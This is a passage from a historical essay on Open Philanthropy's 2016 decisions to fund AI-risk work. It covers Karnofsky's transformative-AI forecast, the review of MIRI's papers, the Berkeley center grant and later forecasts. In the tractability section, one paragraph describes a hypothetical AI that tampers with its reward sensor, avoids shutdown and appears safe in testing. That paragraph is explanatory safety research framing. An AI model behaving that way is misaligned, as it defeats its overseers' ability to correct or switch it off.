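- an equal share for each: *5 + 9 × 1 = 14 units*

Spreading the money is better in this case only because the causes are fairly similar. By the same arithmetic, concentrating it is better once the best cause is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepted that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. But once he allowed for doubts about his own way of modeling expected value, he did not believe the differences were that large. He thought of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark", which someone who used Bostrom's numbers for the future could not accept.

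He also imagined people with different values making an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich. They might well agree that whoever ended up with most of the money should spend some of it on everyone's causes. If his guess about diminishing returns was right, the rich person's favorite cause would lose half of what it could have gained, but the other causes would gain far more than they would without the agreement.

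Another reason was that a funder of long shots needs to back several to learn anything about its own judgment. Karnofsky named AI as a cause where Open Philanthropy thought it was more likely than not to have no impact. A funder that supports ten unrelated causes, each with a 10 percent chance of a hit, has about a 65 percent chance of at least one hit. If it supports only AI and gets no hit, it can't tell whether it chose badly or was unlucky.

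### A calculation Karnofsky overruled

Later in December he had to decide how much Good Ventures should give to GiveWell's top charities, and how much it should save. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, imagined four ways in which saved money might later do five times as much good as those charities. One was that a cause such as AI or pandemic preparedness might come to need billions of dollars. He gave each possibility an independent 10 percent chance:

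*1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34*

*0.34 × 5 = 1.7*

Even if saved money were otherwise worthless, each dollar would then do about 1.7 times as much good as a dollar given to the top charities now. Taken alone, this estimate favored giving those charities as little as possible. Karnofsky still recommended giving them $50 million, about the same as at the end of 2015.

He gave several reasons. His views on the question were unstable, and sudden changes would make it hard for charities and other donors to plan. He did not want to divide the money using his own "non-robust expected-value estimates". He also thought he would fall short of his own moral standards if he gave nothing to proven ways of helping the poor in order to save for speculative projects, and he gave AI as an example. He wasn't sure this intuition was reasonable, but he followed it.

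### Transformative AI

The argument for working on AI had come out in May 2016, in a series of blog posts. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He added a more detailed definition, under which any one of these would probably qualify:

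- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that drives such a transition
- AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of its wages, at roughly the cost of human workers
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology based on AI that drives such a transition itself

"Transformative AI" covers more than "superintelligence", which Bostrom used for a mind far better than ours at virtually everything. A system that greatly sped up biological research but could do little else might still count. The broad definition makes a forecast easier to defend, because it can come true in more ways.

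Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 percent probability of transformative AI by 2036. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would agree, and highly confident that it would give at least 1 percent. Beckstead had suggested naming this kind of minimum in 2010.

### The basis for the 10 percent

Surveys of experts supported the figure, but Karnofsky did not rely on them much. In the survey he considered most useful, leading researchers named the year by which they saw a 10 percent chance of AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He suspected most had answered without much thought, and that people who take part in such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. Hardware trends were even less helpful. Affordable computers might already match the processing power of a human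 brain, or might do so within 20 years, but that does not mean anyone knows how to program them.

Karnofsky gave more weight to recent progress in deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data. In a well-known image recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, below the 5.1 percent of a trained human. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players, in four games out of five. The same general method was working on very different tasks. Karnofsky thought one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality might be enough for transformative AI.

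His most important source was a long series of conversations with the young AI researchers Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah. With three others, they were writing a list of the core open problems in AI, meaning kinds of human reasoning that machines could not do. It was not clear that the list was very long, or that any of the problems required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the researchers' own estimates pointed to a probability of 10 percent or more.

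Karnofsky argued that this was different from Pascal's mugging, because he could say what would have lowered his estimate. A longer and more varied list of open problems would have lowered it, as would more pessimistic advisers. He could also tell 10 percent from smaller probabilities. For example, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5 percent chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

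This is a good answer to the charge that Karnofsky had made the number up, but the list of problems and most of the conversations were unpublished. He acknowledged that he could not expect to convince readers who did not already trust his advisers. Some prominent researchers thought he was far too early. Andrew Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### Importance

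Karnofsky argued for AI as a cause in a companion post published the same day, using Open Philanthropy's three criteria. He expected AI to do more good than harm, through benefits such as better medical diagnosis and faster science. He worried about two kinds of global catastrophe. Authoritarians or terrorists might misuse a very powerful system, or a system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways its developers neither wanted nor noticed in time. He was less inclined to work on job losses, which he expected to develop gradually and attract more attention.

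He openly appealed to expected value here. Because Open Philanthropy was interested in unlikely events with enormous effects, he considered AI an outlier in importance. He thought the stakes were so much higher than in US policy that they more than made up for there being only a 10 percent chance of the work being relevant within 20 years. If he had thought the chance was negligible, AI would still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but with a lower priority.

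The 10 percent is only the chance that the technology arrives. To estimate a grant's expected value, a donor also needs the chance that the technology causes a catastrophe and the share of that risk the grant would remove. Karnofsky gave no number for either. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident did not have "a high overall likelihood", since people would try to prevent it, but that it might be likely enough to matter a great deal.

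The missing numbers make a large difference. Suppose, to invent one, that transformative AI has a 5 percent chance of killing all seven billion people if it arrives. The expected loss over 20 years is:

*0.1 × 0.05 × 7,000,000,000 = 35,000,000 lives*

To do as well as the grants in Karnofsky's April example, a $1 million grant would have to prevent 500 of those deaths in expectation, by removing 1/70,000 of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent, it would have to remove 1/7,000. Even if everything Karnofsky wrote about timing is right, it doesn't show whether a particular grant would achieve this.

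### Neglectedness and tractability

Few of the many people working on AI in 2016 worked on its risks. Most organizations working on those risks were connected to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, a new nonprofit research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think any technical work would be out of date by the time powerful AI arrived. The forecast weakened this objection, because AI that arrived within 20 years was more likely to resemble the systems of 2016. He had also learned of specific problems that researchers could start on.

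One of them concerned reinforcement learning. A program that plays Atari games receives its score as the reward, so it learns to play well. A much more capable system acting in the real world might discover that it can tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, and that it should avoid being switched off so that nobody can repair the sensor. It might look safe in testing because it would not yet have the ability or opportunity to do this. The challenge is to design a system that pursues the intended goal rather than the reward signal.

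Karnofsky thought funding such research would increase the number of skilled people thinking about the risks, even if the research itself led nowhere. He considered slow, steady support for a new field one of the things philanthropy does best. This argument makes the case for funding less dependent on any single project, but it makes failure harder to recognize.

Karnofsky also saw ways the work could do harm. Alarming publicity could lead governments to regulate AI, which he thought would probably be unhelpful or worse at that point. Poorly designed research could make the subject look less serious to leading scientists. Partly for these reasons, the commitment for 2016 was more in senior staff time than in money. He saw few projects ready for a grant, and planned to review the decision after about a year.

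### The AI researchers and the "echo chamber"

Before announcing the priority, Open Philanthropy's staff asked AI researchers outside their circle what they thought, making a particular effort to reach skeptics. They requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time of the post, about three-fourths of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Most of these people had not spent much time on the risks, and most seemed generally supportive of the plan. Only a couple were highly skeptical.

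This made Karnofsky slightly more positive about the cause. A small shift seems about right, because a few well-known researchers whom he suspected of being highly skeptical had declined to talk, and it is easy to be supportive in a short, confidential conversation with a funder who might pay for research in your field.

He listed his remaining doubts at the end: the forecast was highly debatable, the leading labs might deal with the risks without help, catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy to prevent, and planning so far ahead might be futile. He also saw a risk that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber", with effective altruists and its closest technical advisers reinforcing its belief that the cause was important.

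Karnofsky described Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and Amodei had been helping him with these questions since at least 2011. There was good reason to worry about these ties, because they make it hard to say how much of the advisers' agreement with Karnofsky was independent. Dylan Matthews had made a similar complaint about the whole movement in 2015.

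People inside the movement have also objected, as Karnofsky himself would once have done, that pursuing a goal as ambitious as reducing AI risk can be more comfortable than it sounds. Friends admire the work, and there is so little feedback that nobody fails visibly, whereas someone who sets out to build a successful app finds out fairly quickly whether it has worked.

He disclosed the friendships and looked for opponents, which helped somewhat. But under the rules he had adopted in April, he was supposed to go ahead with a grant that his friends strongly supported and outsiders ignored, provided he had taken such precautions. The rules included no clear way to recognize when his friends were wrong.

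### The forecast ten years later

His friends were right to take rapid progress seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated it even more.

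By November 2026, forecasters were arguing about the next few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development much. Such a system would probably count as transformative under Karnofsky's detailed definition. Their biggest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

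Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that the estimate was evidence only about how much AI was speeding up AI research. Progress in other fields might still be slow if developers could not collect the data they needed. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that Ege Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

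Even Erdil's 20 percent is twice Karnofsky's minimum, though it is for a more demanding kind of AI and with more than seven years of the original 20 left. Karnofsky had said "at least" 10 percent, so these numbers do not contradict him, but a funder who had read his figure as a best guess would have underestimated the probability. An earlier arrival makes his decision to hurry look better, but it also leaves less time for the slow growth of a research field, the main thing he had hoped to fund.

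## The 2016 grants to MIRI and the Berkeley center

In August 2016, three months after Karnofsky published the case for AI as a priority, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for research on making advanced AI safe. MIRI received $500,000 for one year. The University of California, Berkeley, received $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year, to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under Stuart Russell.

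| | MIRI | Berkeley center |
|---|---|---|
| Grant per year | $500,000 | $1,111,110 |
| Length | One year, with a strong chance of renewal | Five years |
| Yearly budget | About $2 million | $1.5 million to $2 million at first, later about $7 million, if fully funded |
| Grant as a share of budget | About 25% | 56 to 74% at first, later about 16% |

### The review of MIRI's papers

Karnofsky had declined to recommend the institute in 2012 partly because outsiders could not tell whether its work was any good. This time Open Philanthropy tried to find out, with Beckstead leading the investigation. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what MIRI's next hire might add. The request also reduced a conflict of interest, since one of the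 reviewers, Paul Christiano, might have worked on some of MIRI's older papers.

The other technical advisers were Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt. Two of the four advisers read each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI presented the fifth result, which it had not yet written up, to Christiano and Daniel Dewey in person. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research might make AI safer.

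All five belonged to MIRI's "Agent Foundations" program, whose goal was a mathematical account of good reasoning. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes an outside reviewer's example of the problem. Nobody knows whether the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is a 7. Standard probability theory gives this a probability of either 0 or 1, because the digit is already fixed. A sensible person who cannot do the calculation would say about 1 in 10.

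The other paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about systems that reason about themselves. A program might install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot simply approve a successor that uses the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar allowed for a fixed number of upgrades. A program that can go through ten rounds of checking may approve a successor that can go through nine, and so on. They wrote software that proves the theorems this requires.

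That paper's outside reviewer thought only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. The two advisers who read it were less sure that it would matter for safety. One expected future AI to rely mostly on rules of thumb instead of proofs, and rated the work "less promising than usual". The other found it about as promising as the proposals in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition.

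The other papers got worse reviews. "Inductive Coherence" describes a procedure whose probabilities settle as it runs through more stages. One reviewer objected that its running time grows double-exponentially. If stage *n* takes 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, the fifth stage takes about four billion steps and the tenth about 10³⁰⁸, far more than any computer could carry out. The reviewer also suspected that there was no general way to tell how close an early answer was to the final one.

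"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" is about making predictions when the correct answers take longer and longer to arrive. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another found mistakes in the proofs, though they looked repairable, and MIRI issued corrections.

Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive. Its advisers compared all the reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

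Karnofsky's forecast that transformative AI might arrive that soon was based mainly on progress in deep learning. The main argument for urgency was therefore also an argument against MIRI's research. The advisers' doubts now look well founded, because the strongest AI systems have come from deep learning and not from a theory like MIRI's.

The review form asked advisers to weigh the probability that each paper would be relevant to safety and its importance if it was. This is expected-value reasoning, but the advisers answered in phrases such as "fairly typical". The adviser who rated Fallenstein and Kumar's paper "less promising than usual" gave three reasons: the problem would probably never arise, if it did it was probably a long way off, and there were probably easier ways around it. Each reason lowers the paper's expected value, but the adviser did not say by how much.

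### MIRI's reply

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative". Soares, its executive director, thought the criticisms were reasonable, meaning he either agreed with them or expected the disagreement to take a longer conversation to settle.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, explained that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. No computer could run the existing theories of ideal reasoning even with unlimited time, so he counted a method as progress if a computer could run it in principle, even if it was far too slow to use. He also agreed that neither of the two logical uncertainty papers with published reviews was particularly compelling alone. One showed how to respect logical relationships, so that two claims that cannot both be true never have probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other showed how to learn from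 patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of pi expects a 5 as often as a 3. The simplest versions of these methods did not work together, and trying to combine them had led to the fifth result, "logical induction", which MIRI considered much more important.

Before the review, Yudkowsky had warned against looking for difficulty. He expected the techniques that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores, and thought a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would say, "Oh I could have thought of that." Soares had also sent Beckstead his predictions of how the outside reviewers would respond.

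| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | Favorable |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unenthusiastic |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | 57% | 35% | Mostly negative |
| "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers with so little time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence. Imagine that good research of this kind has an 80 percent chance of getting poor reviews and bad research has a 95 percent chance. Someone who starts with even odds that the research is good should then lower the probability only slightly:

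*0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.46*

But a donor who accepts this has almost no way to tell if the research is bad. Open Philanthropy recognized this problem and knew of no better test than those it already used, such as long conversations with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers.

Soares thought the real disagreement was about strategy. He thought making a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be much harder than the advisers expected. He was also more hopeful than they were that basic research could change what kind of powerful AI people built first. Better reviews of individual papers would not have settled either question.

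### Why MIRI got $500,000

Open Philanthropy did not fully trust its own verdict, because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work and Christiano, who had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. If the research was better than it looked, supporting it could be very valuable, especially since traditional funders were unlikely to pay for it. This is the reasoning behind hits-based giving, but Open Philanthropy did not publish a probability with the grant.

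In 2017, Dewey thought there was about a 10 percent chance that MIRI's kind of research, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build safe AI. That is far higher than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. He would have said about 20 percent if there were little other safety research, but he expected methods that teach AI to reason from human examples to make MIRI's theory less necessary. He was still ambivalent about paying MIRI to expand this research, partly because he thought other safety research would draw more scientists into the field.

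Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognize MIRI's past work. MIRI had written in depth about the value alignment problem as early as 2001, when few others paid it much attention, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. An expected-value calculation includes only a gift's effects, so past achievements matter only if they predict future ones or if rewarding them encourages other people. Open Philanthropy made the first of these arguments, since it thought MIRI had done good in ways that would have been hard to foresee and might well do so again.

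Open Philanthropy also expected the grant to increase the number of careful safety researchers and the variety of their approaches. Some of MIRI's staff had just begun a second program, closer to machine learning, which might turn out better than the first. Open Philanthropy also counted the two organizations' shared values, particularly those of effective altruism, in MIRI's favor. Shared values are a natural reason to trust a grantee, but they do nothing to reduce the danger of an echo chamber, which Karnofsky had warned about in May.

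Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's core work. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often led mainstream researchers to dismiss the alignment problem, or to avoid safety research for fear of being associated with MIRI. More money for MIRI could therefore do some harm as well as good.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. At that rate, $500,000 would pay for one or two. MIRI had at least $2.4 million in reserve, more than a year's spending, so it was in no danger of closing.

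Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any grant from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the amount it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". The amount was similar to what it expected to give fairly strong academic researchers in the field, and it left much of MIRI's funding gap unfilled. When Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2017, it explained that a large first grant might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended, particularly because it had made so few other AI safety grants.

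A large grant would also have endorsed MIRI, and the effects of that endorsement could have mattered more than the research the money paid for. Other donors might have copied the grant, or it might have put off academics who disliked MIRI. Open Philanthropy did not try to estimate these effects, and it chose the sum more by judging how strong an endorsement it would convey than by calculation.

### The case for an academic center

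The new Berkeley center had no papers to review, so Open Philanthropy based its case on Russell and on what an academic center could do for AI safety. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused than Russell on the risks it cared about, and he had a good reputation throughout AI. The center would also involve three other Berkeley professors and four from Cornell and Michigan.

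One of the proposed topics was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that cleans a bathroom with a white dress because nobody has told it that the dress is worth more than a clean floor. A robot that had learned from watching people might avoid this mistake. Other topics were how to give a machine goals that depend on vague words such as "health", and how to allow for people's inconsistency.

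Open Philanthropy hoped the center would help establish AI safety as a field. Students and researchers would find it easier to learn about the subject and perhaps build careers in it, and people already working on safety could spend more time on it. A well-funded center at a major university would also help make the work a normal part of computer science. MIRI could do much less for the subject's standing and, according to Open Philanthropy, had sometimes damaged it.

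Open Philanthropy was studying how philanthropists had built other fields, and it had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centers. This is reasonable support for the plan, but it has the same weakness as the history behind hits-based giving, because unsuccessful efforts may have paid for just as many centers.

The money was likely to make a difference, because Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce such a center without substantial new funding. He had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of it was already committed or soon would be. Open Philanthropy did not wait for the National Science Foundation to decide on his application for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, because competition for those grants was strong and a decision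 was months away.

Open Philanthropy listed no reservations about the Berkeley grant, so readers learned much more about what might go wrong with MIRI's $500,000 than with Berkeley's $5.6 million. University scientists face other checks, including peer review and competition for jobs, but these mostly test whether research is good science, not whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. Open Philanthropy also disclosed no conflicts of interest for the Berkeley grant. When MIRI announced its own grant, it gave Christiano's affiliation as UC Berkeley. That does not mean he had any part in the decision, but Open Philanthropy could usefully have mentioned the connection.

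When it made the Berkeley grant, Open Philanthropy estimated a 50 percent chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider the center's reputation in the field reasonably good. It had begun recording such forecasts to check their accuracy. This one is useful for that purpose, but the grant itself would supply more than half of the $2 million, and the center could meet both conditions without reducing the risk from AI.

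Neither grant came with an estimate of risk reduced per dollar. Under the assumptions used earlier for the 2015 grant, the MIRI grant had to remove about 1/140,000 of the risk, and the Berkeley grant about 1/12,600, to do as well as a health charity that saves a life for $1,000. Both reductions seem possible, but it is hard to judge whether the grants would achieve them from a 50 percent chance of a good reputation for Berkeley and poor reviews of MIRI's papers.

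### The other AI grants of 2016

Open Philanthropy judged its smaller grants in a similar way, by the people, the plan and whether anyone else would pay. In June it supported the economist Robin Hanson, who wanted to spend three years analyzing a future in which AI develops as software steadily accumulates and nobody controls all of it. Open Philanthropy did not think this was necessarily the most likely future, but Hanson already had an outline and would probably have turned to other work without the money.

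Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000 in general support, although it thought the institute was fairly likely to raise most or all of what it needed without the grant. The institute's plans for the year included news coverage and a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons as well as work on AI. Open Philanthropy doubted that the campaign would achieve much, but saw it as a way to learn what the institute could do outside AI.

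Good Ventures' *Electronic Frontier Foundation — AI Scenarios and Social Impacts* records a grant to the digital rights group for early work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) records a small grant for research on strategic questions. Two much larger grants went to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, a leading center for deep learning, and to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

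| Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million |
| Future of Humanity Institute | About $2 million |
| MIRI | $500,000 |
| Robin Hanson, George Mason University | $277,435, including $12,910 added in 2017 |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $100,000 |
| AI Impacts | $32,000 |

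These come to about $11 million, which is the 2016 total for AI in Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. Open Philanthropy recommended more for each of its other main causes: about $21 million for biosecurity, $20 million for criminal justice reform and $15 million for farm animal welfare. A funder who ranked causes by Bostrom's numbers would be unlikely to divide the money this way. But Karnofsky had found few AI projects ready for a grant, so the division does not show that he considered AI less important. He wrote that AI was a cause with a very long time horizon, and that he could not yet point to any tangible impact.

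### What became of the two recipients

Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI thoroughly after two years, but in 2017 it renewed the grant early and increased it to $3,750,000 over three years, or $1.25 million a year, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparably qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

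None of the outside reviewers in 2016 had seen this result, so this review counted for more than a lone enthusiastic review usually would. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy skeptical, but it was now more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This is an expected-value argument that uses "nontrivial" instead of a numerical probability. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then and worried less about what a large one would signal, a consideration unrelated to the quality of MIRI's research.

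MIRI later lost confidence in the strategy these grants had supported. In early 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, because it thought research was very unlikely to make AI safe in time. It now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. This advocacy may be one of the unpredictable effects that Open Philanthropy had expected MIRI to have, but the 2016 reviewers were not trying to evaluate it.

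Berkeley's center stayed closer to its original plan. In 2019 it received another $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the original rate. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) still described the center's aim as redirecting AI research towards "provably beneficial systems".

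The center invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth annual workshop, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). A workshop of that size suggests the center has helped to build a field, as Open Philanthropy hoped, although AI safety also grew quickly in many other places during those ten years and might have done so without the center.
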